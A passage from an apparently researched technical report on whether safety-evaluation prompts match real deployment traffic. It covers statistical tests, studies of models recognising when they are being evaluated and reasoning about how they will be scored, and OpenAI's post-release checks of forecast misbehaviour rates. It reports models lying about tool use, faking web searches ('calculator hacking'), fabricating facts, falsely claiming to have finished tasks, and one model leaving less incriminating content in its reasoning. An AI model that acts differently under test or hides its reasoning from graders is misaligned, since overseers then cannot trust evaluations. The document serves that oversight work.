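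Suppose the auditor in the running example compares the same 500 evaluation lengths with a fresh sample of 100,000 user prompts every month. Nearly all the chance variation comes from the 500 evaluation prompts, which never change. If traffic doesn't change either, the twelve monthly tests are almost the same test, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is only slightly above 5%. But if the first test misses a mismatch, the other eleven will probably miss it too, so a year of non-rejections is hardly better evidence of a match than a single one. To find out whether traffic is changing, the auditor should compare the months with each other, because with 100,000 prompts on each side the threshold is 0.006 instead of 0.061.

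Repeating the test with new evaluation prompts is riskier. Suppose a developer writes a new suite whenever the previous one fails, and the test has 80% power to detect the mismatch that the developer's suites usually have. Each suite has a 20% chance of passing, so there is a 67% chance that at least one of five passes. The report on the passing suite would show an ordinary non-rejection unless the developer disclosed the failures.

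### From images and model outputs to prompts

Rabanser and colleagues left natural language to future work, so their detection rates can't be applied directly to prompts. The relation between the size of a changed group and the KS distance also holds for prompts, because it is arithmetic. Suppose a new group of users sends 10% of traffic, and the evaluation matches everyone else's prompts. If the new group's word counts differed from the rest as much as the two OpenAI models' word counts differed from each other, the KS distance would be 0.065, just above the auditor's threshold. By Massey's bound, the test would have at least a 57% chance of detecting the group. For reading ease, where the two models differed by less than 0.13, the distance would be below 0.013 and the test would almost certainly miss the group.

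Real prompts may be harder to tell apart than these model outputs. Dima and colleagues obtained all their texts from a few short templates, so differences between the models stood out. User prompts vary much more within any group. Seegmiller and Preum's 192 comparisons of real prompt collections are closer to the auditor's problem, but nobody planted the differences, so there is no way to tell when a test misses one.

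The image results also favor features related to the model's task, such as a score that predicts failure. But a classifier that produces such a score can also miss some shifts, just as the image classifier's outputs barely changed when the images were blurred.

An auditor with access to the text of user prompts can run a planted-shift experiment. The auditor would first draw many random samples of 500 prompts from traffic, test each against a separate part of the traffic, and check that about 5% of the tests reject. The auditor would then remove every prompt about medicine from the samples and count the rejections again. If the test rejected in only 8% of those runs, a non-rejection for the real evaluation suite would be almost no evidence that the suite included medical prompts. The auditor would need to repeat the experiment for each kind of omission that seemed worrying.

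## Comparisons of real prompts with evaluation prompts

Researchers comparing collections of real prompts don't know the true difference in advance, so they need another baseline. One option is to measure how much random subsets of a single collection differ from each other. Seegmiller and Preum did this for their comparisons of WildChat prompts across periods, user groups and places.

### How much real prompts differ among themselves

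Seegmiller and Preum built 192 pairs of prompt collections from the opening messages of 479,000 English-language conversations. In 64 pairs, one collection held prompts up to a certain date and the other held prompts from a later month. Another 56 pairs compared groups of users, sorted by how early they first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day. The remaining 72 compared prompts from different places, such as California and Moscow.

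The comparison used three measures of similarity between two collections of prompts. MAUVE sorts the prompts' embeddings into clusters and compares how the two collections are spread across them. The Δ-score is the probability that a random prompt from the second collection is at least as typical of the first collection as a random prompt from the first, so it is 0.5 when the two match. BLEU measures the overlap in words and short phrases. On all three, a lower score means a larger difference.

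| Collections compared | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subsets | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | | |
| Different user groups | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% |
| Different periods | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% |
| Different places | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% |

By contrast, the fourth measure, perplexity, placed different user groups slightly closer together than random subsets. An auditor who relied on it alone would have concluded that all groups send much the same prompts.

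The last two columns show how a model trained on one collection performed on prompts from the other. For each pair, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned two copies of the same small model. They trained one copy on the first collection and the other, which they call the oracle, on prompts that matched the test prompts in period, user group or place. Both copies then answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which response was better or declared a tie. They repeated this with three base models.

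Seegmiller and Preum report that the copy trained on mismatched prompts lost an average of 73% of these head-to-head comparisons. A slightly worse answer and a useless one both count as losses, so this loss rate doesn't mean that performance fell by 73%. It also doesn't measure how often a model does something harmful.

Differences between prompts predicted the loss rate poorly. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods on all three measures in the table, yet their loss rate was twice as high. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for different periods, but their loss rate was 77%, compared with 44% for different periods.

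The study's design probably explains part of this result. For a test on month 5, the oracle might be trained on months 0 to 5 and the model it was compared with on months 0 to 2, so a large share of their training data came from the same months. The user groups did not overlap in this way. High-volume users also tended to send many variants of one template. Seegmiller and Preum kept the oracle's training prompts separate from the test prompts, but near-copies could still have ended up in both sets and given the oracle an unfair advantage.

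The similarity scores are more useful to an auditor than the loss rates. The distance between two months of the same product's traffic shows how much mismatch to expect even from a suite made entirely of last month's prompts. If the evaluation prompts are much further from current traffic than that, their age can't be the only reason.

### Benchmarks and simulated users

Kaur compared adversarial prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Two benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 when Kaur compared their words and 0.19 when comparing their embeddings. A benchmark prompt and a real query had an average similarity of about 0.06 on either measure.

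Kaur also found that the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (distances of 0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). Combining several adversarial benchmarks may therefore add variety without bringing the prompts closer to what users send.

A more realistic evaluation might have a language model play the user over a whole conversation. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 such simulators. They took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, extracted what each user wanted, and gave that goal to a simulator, which talked to an assistant. The simulated and real conversations covered the same topics by design.

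Mehri and colleagues compared behaviour by having a language model describe how each user made requests, supplied background and responded to the assistant. They sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when each cluster has the same share of both collections. On coding, the divergence was 0.028 for real users with similar goals and 0.246 to 0.608 for the simulators. On writing, it was 0.020 for real users and 0.411 to 0.660 for simulators.

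When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text of the conversations instead, the divergence was low for every simulator, so an auditor using only that comparison would have seen a match. They attribute the low scores to shared vocabulary and subject matter, which is plausible because each simulator had the real user's goal. The larger gap depends on a language model's descriptions of behaviour, but people could see the same patterns. Given three descriptions, two from the same cluster, 15 volunteers picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

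### Language models as detectors

A language model can also read a conversation and judge whether it comes from an evaluation or from a real user. Its answer can be treated like any other feature, with the value 1 for "evaluation" and 0 for "real". This resembles a classifier test, but the auditor doesn't have to train the classifier on part of the sample. The answer also matters because a model that recognises an evaluation may behave differently during it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

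Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released in late 2025, to generate the responses and, in separate calls, to classify the finished transcripts.

| Source of transcripts | Number | Classified as evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 300,000 | 5.38% |
| Tests for scheming | 10,000 | 99.99% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 1,000 | 100% |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | 3,000 | 100% |
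| AIME (competition mathematics) | 1,000 | 99.93% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 360 | 98.89% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 809 | 99.51% |

The KS distance between any of these evaluations and real traffic is therefore at least 0.93 on this feature. An auditor would need very few transcripts to detect a difference this large. If two evaluation transcripts came from the same population as the traffic, GPT-5.2 would have a 0.3% chance of classifying both as evaluations.

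GPT-5.2's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or instructions to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified often came from users who were casually testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The evaluations were mainly exam questions, coding problems and elaborate scenarios, so these results don't show that GPT-5.2 could recognise every kind of safety test. A short, casually worded harmful request might be much harder to recognise.

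A model may also be able to recognise a test when asked, yet not think about it unprompted. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of the tests for scheming, 1.2% of the tests for cheating and 0.018% of real traffic. Its reasoning never mentioned this in the capability evaluations, although GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all of them when asked.

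They also looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone will check or score the output. It appeared in 62% of the tests for scheming, 76% of the tests for cheating and 0.12% of real traffic. A separate monitor rated, from 0 to 100, how much this reasoning affected the model's decisions. The average was 50.5 for scheming, 72.7 for cheating and 0.08 for real traffic. The ratings depend on another model's judgment, but they suggest that the mismatch between these tests and real traffic could change the failure rate.

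### Results from other detectors

The detection rate depends on the detector and on how the auditor phrases the question. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. From a list of 20 questions, such as whether a real person needed the output or someone would score it, they used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five for each model. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated an evaluation.

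The AUROC is the probability that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random deployment transcript, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The reported values ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

These figures also imply a minimum KS distance. If a deployment transcript scores lower than a share $u$ of the other deployment transcripts, it can score lower than a share of at most $u+\Delta$ of the evaluation transcripts, where $\Delta$ is the KS distance. Averaging over all values of $u$, and remembering that no share can exceed 1, gives

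$$\text{AUROC}\le 1-\frac{(1-\Delta)^2}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\ge 1-\sqrt{2(1-\text{AUROC})}.$$

The KS distance is therefore at least 0.31 for the weakest models and 0.53 for the strongest. With samples of 413 and 333, the rejection threshold is 0.10, so a KS test would easily reject the null hypothesis for all 12 models.

The separation is still less clear than in OpenAI's study, perhaps because Li and colleagues took their deployment transcripts from public sources, which included some unusual material such as prompts written by red-teamers. The models also often mistook real work for a test. In one experiment with real coding sessions, they classified the session as an evaluation in about half of their answers, compared with 5.38% for GPT-5.2 on ChatGPT traffic.

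The wording of the question could reverse a model's answer. On SWE-bench and GDPval (a collection of professional tasks), GPT-5.4 answered "evaluation" at most 5% of the time when asked about the motivation behind the request, but more than 89% of the time when asked where the transcript came from. In one GDPval task, the user requests a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and mentions that someone will grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that real work gets reviewed too.

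The judgments also depended on which model had written the replies. Li and colleagues attribute 11.25% of the variation in scores on the coding sessions to this. In a follow-up, they kept only the user's first message and the reply. Replacing the original reply with one from the judging model lowered the average score by 0.31 for sessions with GPT-5.4 but by only 0.08 for those with Claude Opus 4.5. A detector that reads whole transcripts can therefore report a mismatch even when the prompts are the same. Williams and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using GPT-5.2 for every reply they compared. An auditor who only wants to compare prompts could hide the replies from the detector.

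### Matching length and topic but not format

Evaluation prompts can match traffic on length and still be easy to tell apart from it. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows this by comparing exam-style benchmark questions with prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users shared online. The benchmark questions originally had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the chat prompts. Devbunova divided the question lengths into 30 bands with about equal numbers of questions, then drew the same number of chat prompts from each band. This left 1,076 prompts on each side.

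A KS test on these lengths can't reject the hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution. The two cumulative curves meet at the edge of every band, so between edges they can differ by at most about 1/30, or 0.033. The threshold for rejection with samples of this size is 0.059, and the p-value is at least 0.59.

Devbunova then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations at the last token of each prompt. The basic probe classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the chat prompts as evaluations. This result is weak evidence by itself, because the probe was trained on those same prompts and had more activations as inputs than prompts to separate. But a version trained on a wider mix of prompts had similar rates, 98.5% and 0%, on prompts held out of training.

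Matching the topics would not have helped either. Devbunova had another model rewrite chat prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems while preserving the task. The basic probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as evaluations. When the rewrites made the prompts sound academic but kept their format, the figure was close to zero. The probe was responding to format, and an auditor who compared only lengths and topics would miss that difference.

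The version trained on the wider mix classified only 7.2% of the rewritten prompts as evaluations. Devbunova concludes that this version learned to recognise the context instead of the format. This is possible, but its training data included other prompts rewritten by the same model, so it may have learned to recognise that model's style.

Neither probe classified any AdvBench or HarmBench prompt as an evaluation, so an auditor using either probe to check for a match would have found no sign that these harmful requests differ from ordinary chats. Larger models can do better. In Li and colleagues' study, at least 90% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to each question identified StrongREJECT, another collection of harmful requests, as an evaluation. A detector's failure to separate two collections may therefore mean only that it hasn't learned to recognise that type of evaluation.

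Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tried to avoid training a probe on differences between datasets by reusing 16 pairs of prompts that had the same task and style and differed only in whether they mentioned a real user or an evaluator. They averaged the difference in a model's activations between the two prompts in each pair to get a direction, then scored other prompts by their position along it. They tested this on 100 WildChat prompts and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty.

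In all six open-weight models that Heidari and colleagues tested, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, which implies a KS distance of at least 0.22. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates this somewhat, and at some layers the score did worse than chance. They acknowledge that the WildChat and MASK prompts also differ in topic, style and length, but argue that these differences are unlikely to explain the result because the direction was derived from carefully matched pairs. Such a direction can still respond to style, however, when the prompts it is applied to differ in style.

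A judge found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to MASK, and the probe's score for a prompt was only weakly related to the judge's score. An auditor can't infer that evaluation prompts resemble deployment traffic just because the model never mentions a test.

### A real difference that the KS test misses

Williams and colleagues also applied their detector to replayed conversations, which are real conversations in which they had regenerated the model's last response. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of 224,000 replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of 300,000 real ones. This is by far the closest match to traffic in their comparison. The difference between the two rates is real, but a KS test would not detect it.

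On a yes-or-no feature, $D$ is simply the difference between the two shares, here 0.0026. The standard calculation gives

$$M=0.0026\sqrt{\frac{224{,}000\times300{,}000}{524{,}000}}\approx0.93,$$

and a p-value of about 0.35. An auditor who followed the usual rule would report that the replayed conversations match real traffic on this feature.

A test of two proportions gives a different answer. If the populations had the same rate, the best estimate of it would be 5.27%, and the difference between the samples would have a standard deviation of

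$$\sqrt{0.0527\times0.9473\left(\frac1{224{,}000}+\frac1{300{,}000}\right)}\approx0.00062.$$

The observed difference is about 4.2 times as large. The p-value is about 0.00003, less than one ten-thousandth of the KS test's.

The KS test misses the difference because of ties. Its standard p-value allows for chance gaps as large as those near the median, but at a rate of about 5%, chance gaps are less than half that size. A permutation test on $D$ would agree with the test of proportions.

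Both tests assume independent draws, but the result would stay significant at the 5% level unless dependence between conversations increased the variance by a factor of about 4.5 or more.

The difference is also very small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.38 percentage points. An auditor with an equivalence margin of half a percentage point could therefore declare the two equivalent on this feature, though not identical.

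The same comparison for the other two signs of evaluation awareness shows why a small KS distance can be misleading when a feature is rare:

| Feature | Replayed | Real | Standard KS p-value | Two-proportion z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation | 5.12% | 5.38% | 0.35 | 4.2 |
| Metagaming in the reasoning | 0.076% | 0.12% | 1.00 | about 5 |
| Reasoning mentions being evaluated | 0.007% | 0.018% | 1.00 | about 3.8 |

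Explicit mentions of being evaluated are 2.6 times as common in real traffic as in the replayed conversations, but the KS distance is only about 0.0001. If the feature were a dangerous failure, an auditor who relied on the KS test would report a perfect match, even though a forecast based on the replayed conversations would predict fewer than half of the failures.

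## Forecasts checked after models were released

Comparing prompts can show that two collections differ, but not how much the difference affects failure rates. To find out, an evaluator can forecast the rates and then measure them after release. Williams and colleagues did this for several OpenAI models with a method called deployment simulation, published in June 2026. The method replays real users' conversations, so its prompts are much closer to deployment traffic than a hand-written suite could be. Its forecast errors therefore show what can still go wrong when the prompts match well.

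### How deployment simulation works

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI wants to know how its successor, GPT-5.4, will behave. The researchers draw user turns at random from GPT-5.2's traffic and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen turn. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply in place of GPT-5.2's. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before. For each kind already tracked, a grader (GPT-5 with instructions to recognise that behaviour) labels the replies, and the share it flags is the forecast rate. After the release, the same graders label GPT-5.4's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

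The study covers about 1.3 million conversations, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as presenting invented facts as true. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the outcomes were already available, so the strongest evidence comes from GPT-5.4.

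### What the researchers fixed in advance

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses, categories, scoring rule and statistical tests in advance. They also fixed the measurement period, from 7 to 21 days after release. They predicted that the simulation would beat two simpler forecasts. One assumes every rate is the same as the previous model's. The other extrapolates from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's collection of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved.

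The paper describes the registration, dated 6 March 2026, as preceding the release, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, and Fortune (2026) reported that the model began rolling out that day. The discrepancy is harmless because the registration still preceded the measurement period, which began on 12 March.

A more important change came on 20 April, after the measurement period had ended, when the researchers replaced their forecasts with new ones from a more realistic version of the simulation. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, so they made the new forecasts without knowing the results, but after the models were released. Once they had seen the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes. One had weakened the Challenging Prompts forecast. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7,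 which made the previous-rate forecast look worse than it was.

| Version of the analysis | Categories in which simulation beat the previous rate | p-value | Categories in which simulation beat Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March forecasts | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April forecasts | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts, mistakes corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

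Only the March forecasts predate the measurement period, and they did not significantly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say that the last comparison with Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05. OpenAI's announcement of the method calls the predictions pre-registered and does not mention the April amendment.

The amendment did not improve every forecast. The system card published at release implies a harassment rate of 46.6 per 100,000 replies. The April forecast was 36.5, and the observed rate was 63.4.

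### Direction and size of the changes

The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Across the three launches, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted seven (54%). Only four of the 13 changes were for GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right while Challenging Prompts got two.

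Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism. No model had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the method predicted no change at each of the three launches. On the other ten changes, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven, and they disagreed only about violent wrongdoing. For the 14 changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, Challenging Prompts was right nine times and the simulation eight. A random sample of traffic therefore seems to predict large changes better, but the comparison rests on few cases.

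Forecasting the size of a rate was harder. The table shows some of the rates that Williams and colleagues report, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
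| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation anticipated that lying about tools would triple, which the previous rate could not do. But it wrongly predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common. The registered scoring rule penalises a forecast according to how improbable it makes the observed count. If the observed rate is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, and both are small, the penalty per reply beyond that of a perfect forecast is about

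$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}-p+q.$$

An error by a given factor therefore counts more in a common category than in a rare one. The simulation did better than the other method on lying about tools and worse on fabricated facts, by almost the same amount. Most of its remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking, and without that category the two methods would have been nearly equal.

OpenAI reports that the forecasts for all three launches were off by a median factor of 1.5, and the paper gives a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, the published rates show that reusing GPT-5.2's rates did about as well as the simulation. Both had a median error of about a factor of 1.5, and the correlation was 0.87 for the reused rates and 0.88 for the simulation. Some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any method that gets the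 rough order right will have a high correlation. The simulation came within a factor of two in 15 of the 20 categories, compared with 13 for the reused rates, but its worst error was a factor of 21, compared with 5.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than the previous-rate forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Looking only at these categories puts the previous-rate forecast at a disadvantage, because it assumes rates won't change and so is wrong by at least that factor in each one. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change that much.

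### The same prompts with different failure rates

The error analysis comes close to a direct test of whether matching prompts is enough. Let $r(X\to Y)$ be the failure rate when model $X$ replies to conversations from model $Y$'s deployment, and $r(X)$ the rate in $X$'s own deployment. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This let them split the forecast error into two factors:

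$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first factor measures the mismatch in prompts, because only the conversations change while the model and the replay system stay the same. The second factor compares replies from the replay system with replies from the live product, using the same model and conversations from the same deployment. For this second factor, a KS test on any feature of the prompts would compare a population with itself.

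The largest errors came mainly from the imperfect replay environment. According to Williams and colleagues, the largest error would have been only about a factor of 2.5 with a perfect environment. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Even with GPT-5.4's own conversations, the replays showed calculator hacking at less than an eighth of the real rate.

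In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. This depends on the tools as well as on what the user asks. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error arose because the software they used to generate the replays differed from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed. In the notation used earlier for prompt lengths, the distributions $P$ and $Q$ were the same but the failure rates $h_P$ and $h_Q$ differed, so no comparison of prompts could have revealed the problem.

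Preparing the conversations can also introduce errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that removing personal information may have led graders to wrongly flag replies as containing fabricated facts, possibly more often for one model than for the other. The card also reports "significant biases" in some estimates, which appeared when GPT-5.4 replayed its own traffic.

In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI switched to comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, instead of with the old model's real traffic. Distortion from the replay environment cancels if it changes both simulated rates by the same factor, but not if the new model uses tools differently.

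The same card reports that the median error was a factor of 1.2 when GPT-5.5 replayed its own traffic, and that the larger errors in rare categories were mostly consistent with noise. Failing to reject equality does not show that the rates are equal. If the graders flagged 10 replies in the simulation and 18 in an equally large sample of real traffic, the difference would count as noise by OpenAI's criterion, although the simulated rate is little more than half the real one. The card also says that OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much in the meantime, so a developer that wants to check a forecast has to keep the measuring procedure fixed until the outcomes are in.

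### Simulating the tools

The environment matters even more for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs or contact other services. A developer can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, and often can't recreate those systems' earlier state. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

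The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. GPT-5.4 judged realism by comparing a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and picking the one it thought was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of the extra resources and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, when the simulating model had all of them.

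This is a classifier test applied to the environment, and it has the same limitation as one applied to prompts. The researchers spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, so the result shows that this particular judge could no longer tell the difference. Comparing the model's behaviour in simulated and real sessions gives better evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's misalignment rates in the two settings barely agreed within the error bars. OpenAI still relies on such simulations. For GPT-6 Astra, it ran one on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as for the preceding model.

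### Old public conversations as a substitute

We can use WildChat to test whether exact matching is necessary, because Sheahan and Carroll forecast the behaviour of current models from WildChat conversations that were two to three years old. About two-thirds of their sample had no more than two user turns, and 3% were just a single greeting. With 100,000 conversations on each side, a KS test can detect a gap of less than one percentage point, so WildChat would almost certainly fail a comparison with 2026 traffic on length or number of turns.

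The WildChat forecasts were still informative. Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts using recent ChatGPT traffic. For most categories, the average error was below a factor of three. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 in late 2025, but even this behavior occurred at similar rates in GPT-5.1's replies to the old conversations and in its deployment.

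A threefold error is still large. With a forecast of 30 failures per 100,000 replies, the real rate could be 10 or 90. For GPT-5.4, a developer could have made a better forecast by assuming that the rates hadn't changed since GPT-5.2, but an outside auditor normally doesn't know the previous rates.

The paper and Sheahan and Carroll's blog post give different figures for the misalignment categories, partly because they cover different models and behaviours:

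| | Paper | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Categories tracked | 20 | 19 |
| Average error when graders see the model's reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Average error when they do not | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The blog post attributes the discrepancy to the additional models. The lists of categories also differ slightly, as the blog post includes biological risk and omits evaluation awareness and sexual content involving minors. Both sources report that hiding the reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see, makes the forecasts only somewhat worse on average. The loss can be much larger for a particular behaviour, and the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

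WildChat forecasts were far less accurate for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That ratio can't describe a typical forecast, since 95% of all WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so a few enormous errors must have raised the average. The general finding is still plausible, because short chats from 2023 contain few situations in which a model could misreport a long task.

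Ranking models may require even less similarity. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that simulates conversations to provoke serious misbehavior. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models. Ordinary chats have little in common with deliberate provocations, so rankings can apparently stay similar even when the prompts differ greatly. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly reflect general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. A ranking also doesn't show how often a model fails, and an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models.

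### Changes in traffic after release

Traffic can change between the forecast and the release, and the new model may attract different requests. For GPT-5.4, the old conversations ended on 31 January 2026 and the measurements began on 12 March. The difference in prompts between the two periods caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5.

Williams and colleagues also compared weekly failure rates and found that the median variation within one model's deployment was greater than the median change from one model to the next. In the categories with the largest changes, the change between models was greater. They caution that OpenAI also altered system prompts during these periods, so the variation may not come only from users' behaviour. If changes in traffic account for much of it, forecasts should use the most recent conversations available. The researchers had instead sampled from a long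 period, hoping to cover more kinds of use.

The measurements for GPT-5.4 stopped three weeks after its release, so they are weak evidence of how people used the model by the summer. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work if a model's capabilities changed suddenly. If a new tool created a use that made up 0.1% of traffic, that use could add up to 100 failures per 100,000 replies under the mixture bound. That maximum is higher than GPT-5.4's observed rate in 15 of the 20 categories, but the new use would be far too small a share of traffic for a KS test on 500 evaluation prompts to detect.

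A replay also covers only one reply. If the new model asks more questions or makes bolder claims, users' next prompts will differ from those in the old conversations. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### Errors that the check after release can't reveal

The researchers excluded the same kinds of traffic, such as enterprise customers' conversations, from the data collected before and after release, so a successful forecast is no evidence about the excluded users.

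Grader errors can go unnoticed in a similar way, because the forecast and the outcome both depend on the graders. If a grader misses half of a model's lies in both samples, the two rates will match, but both will be half the true rate. Many of the deception graders rely on the model's written reasoning, which may become less revealing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

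Both measurements can miss very rare failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of failure takes more data than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in GPT-5.4's deployment at a rate of about one in 35,000 replies or higher, and their audit of 700,000 conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in a sample that size, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

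The calculation assumes that the audit detects every new behaviour that appears at least ten times. The only support for this assumption is that the audit would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1. That behaviour was unusually common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.
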